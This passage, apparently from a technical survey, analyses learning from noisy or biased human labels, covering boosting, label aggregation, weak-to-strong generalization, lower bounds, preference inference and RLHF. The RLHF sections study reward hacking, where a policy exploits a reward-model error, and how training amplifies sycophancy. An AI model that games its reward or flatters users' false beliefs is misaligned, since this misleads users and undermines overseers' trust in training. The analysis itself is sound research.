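LDA loses less than two percentage points of accuracy in that simulation, but boosting can lose far more. Boosting builds a classifier as a weighted vote of simple rules, adjusting one weight at a time to reduce a convex loss. AdaBoost, the best-known method, uses the exponential loss, and LogitBoost uses a form of the logistic loss. In *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters*, Long and Servedio (2010) prove that for every such loss and every rate of symmetric noise between 0 and ½, there is a small dataset on which boosting learns a perfect classifier from correct labels but does no better than a coin flip from noisy ones. Stopping training early or limiting the total weight does not prevent this.

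An example with two features and three kinds of email, all of them spam, shows how this happens. The score is w₁ times the first feature plus w₂ times the second. Suppose people flip 10% of the labels and training minimises the logistic loss. The names in the table follow *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009), which analyses a larger version of the problem.

| Kind of email | Share | Features | Score after training on noisy labels |
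|---|---|---|---|
| Large-margin | 1/4 | (1, 0) | 2.32 |
| Puller | 1/4 | (0.01, 0.05) | 0.96 |
| Penaliser | 1/2 | (0.01, −0.01) | −0.16 |

Any filter with a positive w₁ and w₂ = 0 classifies all three kinds of email correctly. With correct labels, training can increase w₁ without limit and reduce the loss towards zero. With noisy labels, a large w₁ adds to the loss, because a large-margin email wrongly labelled "not spam" has a loss about equal to its score, so training settles on a w₁ of about 2.3. That gives the other two kinds a score of only 0.023, whereas their logistic loss would be lowest at a score of 2.2, the logarithm of the nine-to-one odds that a label is right. Increasing w₂ raises the pullers' score five times as fast as it lowers the penalisers', so the average loss falls until w₂ reaches about 18.8. By then the penalisers, which are half of the population, have a negative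 score and are misclassified, even though 90% of the labels are right for every kind of email.

Researchers disagree about what causes the failure. In *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023) blame the model class, linear separators, rather than the loss or the algorithm. They are right that a richer class removes the problem. A filter that could score each kind of email separately would give all three a score of 2.2. But the 0–1 loss has no floor on this example even with the linear class, so the failure depends on the combination of loss and class.

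Changing the loss can also introduce error. The "unhinged" loss, 1 − z, continues below zero, where the hinge loss stops. Symmetric noise therefore scales every linear classifier's surrogate risk by the same factor and adds the same constant, so the minimiser stays the same if the weights have a fixed maximum length. In *The perils of being unhinged*, Long and Servedio (2021) show that this minimiser can be poor even without noise. They give another three-point dataset that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, on which minimising the unhinged loss produces an error of ½. The loss keeps falling as margins grow on emails that the filter already classifies correctly, and those gains can outweigh the mistakes. In this case the loss causes the whole floor, and noise adds nothing to it. Long and Servedio note that the unhinged loss has still given reasonable accuracy on natural data.

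### Combining labels before training

In the boosting example, the floor comes from labels that are right on average but individually uncertain. Cheng and Duchi (2026) prove in *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* that combining several labels for each input before training can remove this kind of floor.

Cheng and Duchi's negative result resembles Long and Servedio's. For any convex, calibrated loss and any linear classifier, they construct a population in which that classifier gives the most probable label at every input, yet training on individual labels finds a classifier whose weight vector is at nearly a right angle to the correct one. More data does not help, since the result concerns the minimiser on the whole population.

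For the positive result, m people label each input independently, and training uses only the majority answer. As m grows, the true risk of the trained classifier approaches the lowest possible. The theorem requires that:

- some predictor in the class gives the most probable label everywhere
- no input has tied labels
- the class allows every score to be multiplied by any positive number
- the surrogate loss goes to zero as the margin grows.

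The proof relies on the majority answer becoming nearly certain at each input, which makes the training data nearly noiseless. A predictor that gives the most probable label everywhere can then bring the loss close to zero by scaling up its scores. Each wrong answer has a loss of at least φ(0), so a predictor that is wrong on a substantial share of inputs cannot get its loss close to zero.

A small number of labels can be enough. In the three-email example, the majority of three labels is wrong 2.8% of the time, and the trained filter still misclassifies the penalisers. With five labels, the majority is wrong 0.9% of the time, and the filter classifies every email correctly.

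Majority voting turns a three-to-two vote and a five-to-nothing vote into the same label, which discards evidence about how uncertain the input's label is. A common statistical intuition is that training should keep all the information in the labels, and keeping the individual labels is more efficient if the model can represent that uncertainty correctly. A linear model usually can't represent it correctly, and Cheng and Duchi show that fitting individual labels can fail even if the model is correct for all but a small fraction of the data.

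They find a similar contrast for ranking. With three or more items and one comparison per input, no convex loss is consistent for the ranking rule they study, even when the model class is unrestricted. But if each input has at least as many comparisons as there are items, fitting the observed frequencies is consistent.

These theorems define the right answer as the most probable label, so combining labels does not remove the excess-risk floor caused by the forged bank notices.

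### When a limited class removes label errors

A limited model class can also produce a model that is more accurate than its labels. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) proves this for squared error, to explain experiments in which a large model outperformed the smaller model that supplied its labels. The argument applies equally when people supply the labels.

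Let f* be the truth, s the average label at each input, and f the member of the class closest to s, which is what training on squared error finds with unlimited data. Write ‖g‖² for the population average of g(X)², and ⟨g, h⟩ for the average of g(X)h(X). The theorem needs two assumptions. The class must contain f*, and it must be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two predictors in the class is also in it. The conclusion is

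‖f − f*‖² ≤ ‖s − f*‖² − ‖f − s‖².

The model's squared error is at most the labels' squared error minus the squared distance between the model and the labels. Charikar and colleagues call this squared distance the misfit.

The proof is short:

1. For any t between 0 and 1, the predictor f + t(f* − f) lies between f and f*, so it is in the class by convexity.
2. Since f is the closest member to s, this predictor is at least as far away: ‖f + t(f* − f) − s‖² ≥ ‖f − s‖².
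3. Expanding the left side gives 2t⟨f − s, f* − f⟩ + t²‖f* − f‖² ≥ 0. Dividing by t and letting t shrink to zero leaves ⟨f − s, f* − f⟩ ≥ 0.
4. Expanding the labels' error gives ‖s − f*‖² = ‖s − f‖² + ‖f − f*‖² + 2⟨f − s, f* − f⟩. The last term is not negative, so dropping it gives the inequality.

Recall the graders who mark long essays one point too high and short ones one point too low, which causes a floor of 1 if the model can tell the lengths apart. Now suppose the model sees only features of an essay's quality, which determine the correct grade, and half of the essays are long at every level of quality. The model can use any function of those features, so the class is convex and contains the truth. The results for three patterns of bias are:

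| Bias on long essays | Bias on short essays | Labels' squared error | Misfit | Model's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| +3 | +1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| +2 | +2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The model learns the part of the bias that all essays share but drops the part that depends on length, because no predictor in its class can express that part. The misfit is 1 in the first two rows, but the remaining error is 0 in one and 4 in the other. So the misfit is a lower bound on how much the model has improved on its labels, not a measure of how much error is left.

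Charikar and colleagues can measure the misfit directly because their labels come from a model that gives one fixed answer per input. A single human label also contains random error, which increases the measured misfit but not the gain over the average label.

When the model class is not convex, a trained model can have a larger true error than the labels it learned from. Suppose the truth is 0, the label is always 2, and the class contains only the constants 0 and 3. Training yields 3 because it is closer to the label, so the model's squared error is 9, while the labels' is 4. If the class contained every constant from 0 to 3, training would yield 2 and the model would match the labels. The class is convex when training adjusts only the final linear layer of a neural network, but the set of functions that a whole network can represent usually is not.

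Charikar and colleagues prove a weaker bound for a model class that does not quite contain the truth. If the closest member is at a squared distance ε from the truth, the bound has an extra term proportional to √ε, as well as terms that shrink as the sample grows. An ε of 0.01 gives an extra term of order 0.1, so even a slightly wrong class can cancel the guaranteed gain.

This result is also in tension with the usual advice to choose a more flexible model. If the class is large enough to contain s, the trained model reproduces the labels exactly, so the misfit and the guaranteed gain are both zero. The best class for learning from biased labels contains the truth and as little of the bias as possible, but a developer can rarely check this without some correct answers.

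### Beyond squared error

*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the inequality to Bregman divergences, which measure how far a convex function at one point lies above its tangent at another. They include squared distance and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between probability distributions. The KL divergence matters for classification because the cross-entropy loss equals it plus a term that does not depend on the model.

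KL divergence is not symmetric, so the direction of training matters. Ordinary training minimises the divergence from the labels to the model. The guarantee requires the reverse, with the model's prediction in the first position:

KL(truth, model) ≤ KL(truth, labels) − KL(model, labels).

Suppose the true probability of a positive is 0.8 at every input, the labeller says 0.9 for half of the inputs and 0.5 for the rest, and the model must give the same probability everywhere. Reversed training gives 0.75. The labeller's divergence from the truth is 0.119 and the misfit is 0.112, so the model's divergence from the truth is the difference between them, 0.007. Ordinary training would give the average, 0.7, with a divergence of 0.026. If the true probability were 0.6, however, ordinary training would come closer to it, so reversed training offers a guarantee but does not always produce the better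 model.

The extension still needs a convex class, and a set of logistic regression models is not convex. Mulgund and Pabbaraju instead train a weighted average of k such models on top of a fixed network. This adds an error term that vanishes as k grows. In their experiments with language and images, a k of about 100 was enough for the gain to follow the misfit closely. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) drops the convexity requirement and adds a residual term to the inequality. Convexity guarantees that this term is zero or negative, which recovers the earlier result. Without convexity it can be positive, and the model may then gain less than the misfit or, as with the constants 0 and 3, do worse than its labels.

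## When can no learner do better from the same labels?

The floors described so far apply to a learner that treats the labels as correct and picks the predictor that fits them best. A learner that uses an accurate model of people's labelling errors can sometimes avoid such a floor. In other cases no learner can, because two different truths would produce the same labels.

### Known and unknown errors

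In the running example, people mark 40% of the forged bank notices as spam. A filter that follows the majority lets the forgeries through, which causes the floor of 0.20. Whether another learner could catch them depends on how often people would mark *genuine* bank notices as spam. Suppose the learner knows that the notices are either all forged or all genuine, and sees that 40% of their labels are "spam":

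| Genuine notices that people would mark as spam | What the learner can conclude | Lowest error it can guarantee with unlimited labels |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, and the learner knows this | the notices are forged | 0 |
| 40%, and the learner knows this | nothing | 0.10 |
| the learner does not know | nothing | 0.10 |

In the first row, the error rates are 60% for forged notices and 5% for genuine ones. The earlier formula for recovering η gives (0.40 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.65) = 1, so the notices are certain to be forged, even though most of their labels are wrong. A learner that follows the majority still has a floor of 0.20, but one that corrects the labels with this formula has none. In the second row, the two error rates add up to one, so the labels carry no information about the notices. In the third row, people may recognise genuine notices well, but a learner can't use this without knowing it.

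A learner can sometimes estimate the error rates from the labels. Im and Grigas explain that if the rates depend only on the true class, it helps to have an anchor point for each class, which is an input that certainly belongs to that class. The share of "not spam" labels on a message that is certain to be spam then equals the rate at which people mislabel spam in general. Anchor points do not help in their three-input example, because the error rates vary from input to input.

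Wrong labels cannot help a learner that makes the best possible use of its data. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) notes that passing examples through a random error process never lowers the best achievable risk, though this does not show which error processes do more harm. The result assumes that the error process stays the same whatever the truth is. It therefore does not conflict with the earlier case in which errors reduced the number of labels needed, because people there leaned towards the more probable class and their errors carried information about it.

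### The two-point argument

Suppose that two targets f₁ and f₂ disagree on a share D of inputs, and that the training data have the same distribution whichever of them is true. Then every learner has an expected error of at least D/2 under one of the two, however many labels it has. The proof takes three steps:

1. Take any classifier h. Where f₁ and f₂ disagree, h can match at most one of them. Its error against f₁ plus its error against f₂ is therefore at least D.
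2. The training data have the same distribution in both cases, so the learner returns any given classifier with the same probability in both. This also holds if the learner makes random choices of its own.
3. Averaging step 1 over the classifiers that the learner might return shows that its two expected errors add up to at least D. The larger one is at least D/2.

This bound is the best possible for a single pair of targets, because a learner that ignores its data and returns f₁ or f₂ with equal probability attains it, with an expected error of D/2 against each.

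For the bank notices, D is 0.20. The coin flip has an expected error of 0.10 whether the notices are forged or genuine, while the majority vote has an error of 0.20 if they are forged and zero if they are genuine. So the argument limits the error that can be guaranteed for a learner without knowing which case holds, but it does not show that the learner will do badly in the actual case.

The data often differ slightly between the two cases. Anahtarci (2026), in *NL-PAC*, gives the general form of the bound:

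larger expected error ≥ (D/2)(1 − TV).

TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of the whole training set, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. It is zero if the distributions are identical and one if a learner can always tell them apart. Suppose people would mark 40% of forged notices and 42% of genuine ones as spam, and the learner knows both figures. The bound is about 0.084 with 100 labels for these notices and about 0.004 with 10,000. When the learner knows both rates, any difference between them makes the floor approach zero as labels are added.

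*Classification with unknown class-conditional label noise on non-compact feature spaces* (2019) shows how much harder learning becomes when the error rates are unknown. It constructs two problems whose noisy labels are nearly alike, although the true probabilities lie on opposite sides of ½ for a large share of inputs. This slows learning but does not create a floor, because the noisy labels still differ slightly between the two problems.

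### Why randomness helps

A learner that flips one coin to choose between f₁ and f₂ still produces a filter that is entirely right or entirely wrong about the bank notices, so one flip is not enough if a guarantee has to hold for nearly every training run and not only on average. A filter that flips a new coin for every notice gets about half of them right in either case.

*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) works out how much this matters when an adversary may choose which labels are wrong. Suppose two targets disagree on a share 2p of inputs, and the labels there are split evenly between them. Whichever target is true, a share p of all labels is wrong. If the targets disagree on only one very common input, a filter that always gives the same answer to the same input must be wrong about it in one of the two cases, and its error is then 2p. This matches the earlier upper limit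 of 2p on the floor for a learner that follows the labels.

Blanc constructs a learner with randomised predictions whose error is at most p plus a margin that shrinks as the data grow. The two-point argument shows that no learner can guarantee an error below p. Blanc's result assumes that the true rule always gives the same answer to the same input and belongs to a class of limited complexity. Random mixtures of rules from that class are not good enough, so Blanc goes outside the class and uses mixtures of majority votes among its rules.

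Randomness at prediction time matters only for common inputs. If the disagreement is spread over many rare inputs, a learner can pick a random answer for each one once and reuse it, and about half of the answers will be right.

### The causal and category theorems

Two of Rodriguez Dominguez's six frameworks return to the two-point argument. The causal theorem assumes a set A of inputs on which people would give the same labels whether the correct answer was y₁ or y₂, as in the second row of the table of bank notices. The conclusion is that, for any learner, there is a possible world consistent with the data in which its excess risk is at least the Bayes risk on A.

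The first part of this claim is right. If two targets disagree throughout A, the two-point argument gives an error of at least P(A)/2 under one of them, where P(A) is the share of inputs in A. This is again a worst-case bound, so the words "some possible world" are necessary.

The reference to Bayes risk is a mistake, because excess risk is the risk left after subtracting Bayes risk. Rodriguez Dominguez defines the true target as a function of the input, so the best predictor makes no errors, the Bayes risk on A is zero and the stated bound gives no information. If the input left the answer uncertain, the Bayes risk would be positive, but even the best predictor would incur it. In Im and Grigas's example, 75% of inputs are ambiguous, and the less probable class has a probability of 0.375 on those inputs. These inputs contribute 0.75 × 0.375, or about 0.28, to the Bayes risk, while the excess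 risk that no learner can avoid is about 0.09.

The proof uses min(p, 1 − p), where p is the probability that the correct answer is y₁ given the input. The theorem works if p is instead the probability, before anyone has seen a label, that the first of the two targets is the true one. A learner's average error over the two cases is then at least min(p, 1 − p) × P(A), and setting p = ½ gives P(A)/2.

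The category-theoretic version supposes that two objects have different true values but the same human representation. A predictor that receives only the representation must give both objects the same answer, so its error on at least one of them is at least half the difference between their values. For example, if essays worth 6.8 and 7.4 are both recorded as 7, a predictor that receives only the 7 is off by at least 0.3 on one of them, and answering 7.1 achieves this minimum. A grading model, however, also receives the essays. It can give them different scores if the average training label differs between essays like the first and essays like the second, as in the earlier example of graders whose impressions varied before they rounded. The theorem also bounds only the larger of the two errors, so by itself it doesn't give the average error over a population.

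### The information-theoretic theorem

Rodriguez Dominguez also derives a floor from the amount of information in a label. The mutual information I(A; B) measures, in bits, how much knowing B reduces uncertainty about A. The rate–distortion function R(D) is the smallest number of bits from which someone could reconstruct the true answers with an average error of D. The derivation has two steps:

1. Training computes the model's parameters Θ from the labels S, so the parameters cannot contain more information about the true answer than the labels do: I(Y*; Θ) ≤ I(Y*; S).
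2. Predictions with an average error of D require I(Y*; Θ) ≥ R(D).

Together these give R(D) ≤ I(Y*; S). If a label carries little information, the error must be large at every sample size.

A small example contradicts this. Suppose half of all emails have one link and half have five. With equal probability, either the five-link emails are all spam and the one-link emails are all genuine, or the reverse. People mislabel 40% of emails at random. Spam and genuine emails are equally common, so a label carries 1 − h(0.4) ≈ 0.029 bits about whether the email is spam, where h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q). For two equally likely answers, R(D) = 1 − h(D), so the theorem implies an error of at least 40% however many labels there are.

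Symmetric noise leaves the best predictor unchanged, though, and a learner can simply adopt whichever of the two rules agrees with more labels:

| Labels in total | Information about the rule | Lowest error this information allows | Actual error of the learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029 bits | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 0.13 bits | 29% | 32% |
| 25 | 0.49 bits | 11% | 15% |
| unlimited | 1 bit | 0% | 0% |

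The theorem holds for a learner with one or two labels but fails for every larger sample. The error is in step 2, which ignores that a filter predicts from the email as well as from its parameters. Without the next email, even a perfect filter's parameters give no information about whether that email is spam, so I(Y*; Θ) is zero. Since R(0) is one bit, the inequality in step 2 fails even if every label is correct.

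What the parameters have to contain is the rule, and each new label adds information about it. Nokleby and Beirami (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Bayes Risk Lower Bounds for Realizable Models*, state a version that works. Let W be the true rule and Zⁿ the whole training set. To reach an excess risk of D, averaged over the possible rules, a learner needs

I(Zⁿ; W) ≥ R(D),

where R(D) now counts the bits needed to describe the rule closely enough. The third column of the table comes from this inequality. More detailed rules need more bits. If the rule is a cut-off somewhere between 0 and 1, for instance, their lower bound on R(D) rises by one bit each time the permitted error halves. Under mild conditions, they find, noise in the training labels has a negligible effect on how fast excess risk can fall as the sample grows.

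The corrected inequality still gives a floor if the labels never depend on some part of the rule. For example, if people mark 40% of forged bank notices and 40% of genuine ones as spam, the labels carry zero bits about whether a notice is forged, regardless of sample size. The inequality then gives an excess risk of at least 0.10, the same as the two-point bound.

### Ambiguous instructions

Two different truths can also produce the same labels when an instruction is ambiguous. Anahtarci studies this for language models that label data in place of people. In the paper's example, someone asks a model to label comments as toxic or safe and wants only literal insults to count as toxic, but the instruction does not mention sarcasm. Given "That was a brilliant move, genius", the model may answer "toxic" because it interprets the comment as a sarcastic attack. It would have given the same answer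 if the person had wanted sarcasm to count, because the instruction would have been the same. Anahtarci calls such labels target-blind.

The paper measures ambiguity using the model's probabilities. A label is admissible for an input if the model gives it a probability of at least τ, for example 0.2. The overlap mass D* is the share of inputs with two or more admissible labels. An admissible labelling gives every input one of its admissible labels, so two such labellings can disagree only on inputs in the overlap. They disagree on all of those inputs if one labelling uses the most probable label everywhere and the other switches to the second most probable label on the overlap. The largest disagreement between two admissible labellings, called the diameter, therefore equals D*. By the two-point argument, every learner has an error of at least D*/2 under some admissible labelling.

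Inputs with more than two admissible labels raise the floor. If an input has k admissible labels, a uniform random guess among them is wrong with probability 1 − 1/k, whichever label is correct. Anahtarci proves that the average of 1 − 1/k over all inputs is the lowest worst-case error any learner can achieve, and random guessing achieves it without using any data.

Anahtarci then audited Qwen 2.5–3B, a small open language model, on 100 synthetic borderline comments. With the first prompt and τ = 0.2, both labels were admissible for 29% of the comments. Subtracting a sampling margin of about 12 points, for 90% confidence, and halving the rest gives a certified floor of 0.084. A paraphrase of the prompt gave a certified floor of zero, because the model then put nearly all its probability on one label. Two control tasks with exact rules also gave zero. With the first prompt, raising the threshold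 τ from 0.1 to 0.4 lowered the certified floor from 0.164 to zero.

Rewording the prompt changed the model's confidence, but this is weak evidence that it made the task clearer to people. Anahtarci therefore warns that a zero does not show that an instruction is unambiguous, and limits the positive result to this model, prompt, threshold and set of comments. The audit also assumes that the labels are target-blind.

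A further test compared the model's admissible labels with two written policies. The narrow policy removed only explicit threats, slurs and targeted abuse, and the broad one also covered veiled harassment. On 100 other comments, 24% of the model's labels were inadmissible when it applied the narrow policy, and 36% when it applied the broad one. The certified floor therefore doesn't carry over to a choice between these policies. The floor allows for labellings that may switch policy from one comment to the next, which no moderator would intend.

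The certificate can also be too low. The two policies gave different results on 76% of the same comments. If whoever wrote the instruction might have meant either policy, the two-point argument applies directly to the pair and gives a floor of about 0.38, more than four times the certified figure. This estimate relies on the model to apply both policies and on someone having thought of them.

Anahtarci repeats the calculation with human labels from ChaosNLI, in which about 100 people judged how one sentence bears on the truth of another. If a label counts as admissible when at least 20% of people chose it, the calculation gives values of 0.26 and 0.39 for two sets of sentence pairs. These values are floors only if any admissible label could be the correct one and the votes don't help identify it. If the majority is usually right, a learner that follows it does much better than these values.

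### Preferences and mistakes

The bank can check its records to settle whether a notice is forged, but nobody keeps a comparable record of what people want. Researchers therefore often try to infer it from what people do. In inverse reinforcement learning, they look for a reward function (a score for each action in each situation) that would explain a person's behaviour.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) treats a person's behaviour as p(R), the output of a planner p applied to a reward function R. The reward function represents what the person wants, and the planner turns those wants into actions, mistakes included. An observer sees only the behaviour. Even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, any reward function fits, because some planner produces that behaviour from it. The simplest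 such planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour. In a less extreme case, someone who always orders tea may like tea and choose well, or may prefer coffee and choose badly every time.

An AI that acts on the wrong reward function can do great harm as judged by the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure this harm by regret, the amount by which a course of action falls short of the best one. They cite a theorem that, whatever the AI does, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the largest possible regret. The half arises as in the two-point argument, here by comparing the reward function that has the widest gap between the best and worst courses of action with its negative. The AI's regret under the first function is how far its reward falls below the best, and its regret under the negative is how far that same reward lies above the worst.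 The two regrets add up to the whole gap, so at least one of them is half of it or more.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual remedy for having too many, does not help here. A planner that ignores its reward, paired with a reward of zero, is hardly more complex to describe than the behaviour itself. Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds almost no complexity, so the explanation that a person pursues R well is about as simple as the explanation that they pursue the opposite of R badly. A realistic account has to specify each bias and its strength, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price that someone will pay. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes it more complex than the degenerate explanations, but they offer this step as a conjecture.

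The conjecture is open to doubt. The degenerate explanations start from the behaviour, so they cannot be simpler than the simplest way of generating it, and that way might involve the person's actual wants and biases. A long list of biases is no evidence against this, since the behaviour is complicated too. The argument may also apply too widely. A "law of nature" that merely lists every event is a degenerate theory of the same kind, yet few physicists conclude that simplicity is a useless guide.

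The reversed pair, a reward function and its negative, is harder to dismiss. Both can account for the same behaviour, but an AI that maximised one would aim for the worst outcome according to the other. By contrast, two physical theories that agree about every possible observation can be used interchangeably. The two reward functions differ in complexity by little more than a minus sign, and which is shorter may depend on the language used to write them.

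Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility that the task can be done. People routinely judge what others want and when they are mistaken, and these judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that they did not learn these assumptions from behaviour alone. A few such assumptions might be enough for an AI to infer the rest from data. Many existing methods assume that people choose better actions more often and otherwise err at random. This assumption rules out the reversed pair, but it treats a person's consistent mistakes as things they want. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a wrong model of this kind can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

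## What happens when people compare answers and the model is trained to win?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots, also relies on the assumption that people usually choose the better option and otherwise err at random. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model can have a floor like those described so far. Training the language model adds a different kind of loss, because it may learn to produce answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

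### From comparisons to a policy

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a public collection of feedback on chatbots. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma, another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source, and the user prefers the second answer. The human label S records which answer the user preferred, but not by how much.

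To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. Each answer y to a prompt has a reward r(y), and the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b is

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% probability of winning. If their rewards differ by 1, the answer with the higher reward has a 73% probability of winning, and if they differ by 3, it has a 95% probability. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of −ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), which is the logistic loss with the difference in reward as the margin. The loss depends only on differences in reward, so adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change it.

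The language model is called a policy, written π, and π(y) is the probability that it gives answer y to a particular prompt. Training starts from a reference policy π_ref, usually a model that has already learned to imitate good answers, and maximises

(average reward under π) − β · KL(π‖π_ref).

The KL divergence here is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over answers drawn from π. It keeps the policy close to the reference, and β sets how strongly. The best policy has a simple form:

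π(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. With β = 0.5, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies an answer's odds against another by e², or about 7.4.

### An accurate reward model can produce a bad policy

The reward model's risk is an average over the answers that people compared, but the policy's loss of true value depends on the answers it ends up giving, which can be very different.

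Suppose the reward model is wrong about only one odd kind of answer, which the reference policy gives once in a thousand times. Ordinary answers have a true reward of 1, and the model scores them correctly, but it gives the odd kind 6 when its true reward is 0. If people compare pairs of answers drawn from the reference policy, only about one pair in 500 includes an odd answer, and the mistake adds about 0.006 to the reward model's expected loss. But with β = 0.5, the best policy for these rewards gives the odd answer 96% of the time, because its reward advantage of 5 multiplies its odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The average true reward falls from 0.999 to 0.04.

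A small average error is therefore not enough to guarantee that the policy performs well. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) bounds the policy's loss by the largest error in the difference between any two rewards, which is 6 in this example.

Ranking accuracy, the share of pairs that a reward model puts in the right order, also doesn't measure the scale of the rewards. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, note that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect on the policy as dividing β by that constant. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair identically and still produce different policies.

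The calculation above uses the exact optimum, but real training may stop well short of it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies policy gradient, the usual training method, which adjusts the policy in small steps. An answer's influence on each step is proportional to its current probability, so wrong rewards for sufficiently rare answers have little effect over a fixed training time. This protection weakens with longer training, because the probability below which an answer is sufficiently rare shrinks exponentially with training time.

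Some reward errors even help training. If the policy is initially more likely to give a mediocre answer than the best one, training on the true rewards can stall near the mediocre answer for an arbitrarily long time. Wrongly giving that answer a low reward prevents the stall. Shang and colleagues prove this for a simplified policy with one prompt and no KL penalty. In their experiments with language models, ranking accuracy was often a weak predictor of performance after RLHF. Versions of ranking accuracy that accounted for how much harm each error would do were usually better predictors, but sometimes still weak.

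### Does every bias cost something?

Rodriguez Dominguez states a theorem about RLHF that would rule out harmless biases. Training maximises U_H = U* + B_H, where U*(π) is the average true utility of policy π's answers and B_H(π) is the average bonus that raters wrongly give them. The theorem assumes that the set of policies is compact, that U* and B_H are continuous and that B_H is not the same for every policy. Its conclusion is that the best policy for U_H always has lower true utility than the best policy for U*.

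Three possible answers are enough to test this. The theorem has no KL penalty, so the best policy always gives the answer with the highest utility.

| Answer | True utility | Raters' utility with bonuses 0, 0.3, 0.1 | Raters' utility with bonuses 0, 0.1, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | **1.0** | **1.0** |
| B | 0.8 | **1.1** | **0.9** |
| C | 0.2 | **0.3** | **0.7** |

With the first set of bonuses, B wins and the policy loses 0.2 of true utility. With the second set, A still wins and the policy loses nothing, although the bonuses differ and the largest is 0.5. Both cases satisfy all the theorem's assumptions, so the theorem is false as stated.

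The proof shows that if the raters' favourite policy is also truly best, its bias is at least as large as that of any other truly best policy. It then concludes "by symmetry" that the two biases are equal, but this would follow only if the second policy were also a favourite of the raters. The proof also extends the equality to every policy, even those far from the best. For those, the premises show only that a policy's bias can exceed the favourite's by no more than the policy's shortfall in true utility. C's bias exceeds the favourite's by 0.5, well below its shortfall of 0.8.

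As with the predictors earlier, an answer displaces the best one when its extra bonus exceeds its shortfall. The loss therefore cannot exceed the difference between the largest and smallest bonus.

### A version of the theorem that works

The KL penalty makes the conclusion true, for a different measure of loss. Let u(y) be the true utility of answer y and b(y) the raters' bonus. Define the penalised true objective as

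J(π) = (average of u under π) − β · KL(π‖π_ref).

Let π* be the policy that maximises J, and let π_H be the policy that maximises the same expression with u + b in place of u. Then

J(π*) − J(π_H) = β · KL(π_H‖π*).

The derivation is short:

1. The formula for the best policy gives π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(u(y)/β) / Z. Taking logarithms gives u(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z.
2. Substituting this for u in J(π) cancels the reference policy and leaves J(π) = β ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*). *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) derives the same identity, with β standing for the reciprocal of the weight used here.
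3. For π* itself the divergence is zero, so J(π*) = β ln Z. Subtracting J(π_H) gives the result.

A KL divergence is zero only if the two policies are identical. The ratio π_H(y)/π*(y) is proportional to e^(b(y)/β), so they are identical only if the bonus is the same for every answer that the reference policy can give. Any bias that varies among the answers to a prompt therefore makes the trained policy worse than π*, however many comparisons people make. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) explains that the penalised objective is strictly concave and has a single best policy, so no other policy can match π*. A bonus that depends only on the prompt leaves the best policy unchanged.

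The size of the cost depends on β. Here is the loss for the two sets of bonuses if the reference policy gives A, B and C equally often:

| β | Loss with bonuses 0, 0.3, 0.1 | Loss with bonuses 0, 0.1, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.011 |
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.033 |
| 0.1 | 0.101 | 0.021 |
| 0.02 | 0.198 | 0.001 |
| no penalty | 0.2 | 0 |

The set of bonuses that changes the winner does the most damage when the penalty is weak. The set that leaves the winner unchanged does the most damage at a moderate penalty, where C, with its large bonus, still gets a noticeable share of the probability.

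The repaired theorem concerns the penalised objective, and average true utility can rise even when that objective falls. If raters double every utility, the bonuses are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2. With β = 0.5, the policy then gives A more often, and average true utility rises from 0.84 to 0.92 while the penalised objective falls by 0.03. That is a loss only for someone who values closeness to the reference policy for its own sake, so a developer who uses the penalty only to keep training stable would welcome this bias.

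### Which way the policy moves

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the formula for the best policy to work out when training makes a behaviour more common. Their example is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. Training multiplies the odds of agreeing by the average of e^(r/β) over the reference policy's agreeing answers, divided by the same average over its correcting answers.

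If every agreeing answer has a reward 1 higher than every correcting one and β = 1, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by 2.7. This raises a 30% rate of agreement to 54%, but a 1% rate to only 2.7%. Training therefore increases agreement less when the model already gives the correcting answer a very high probability.

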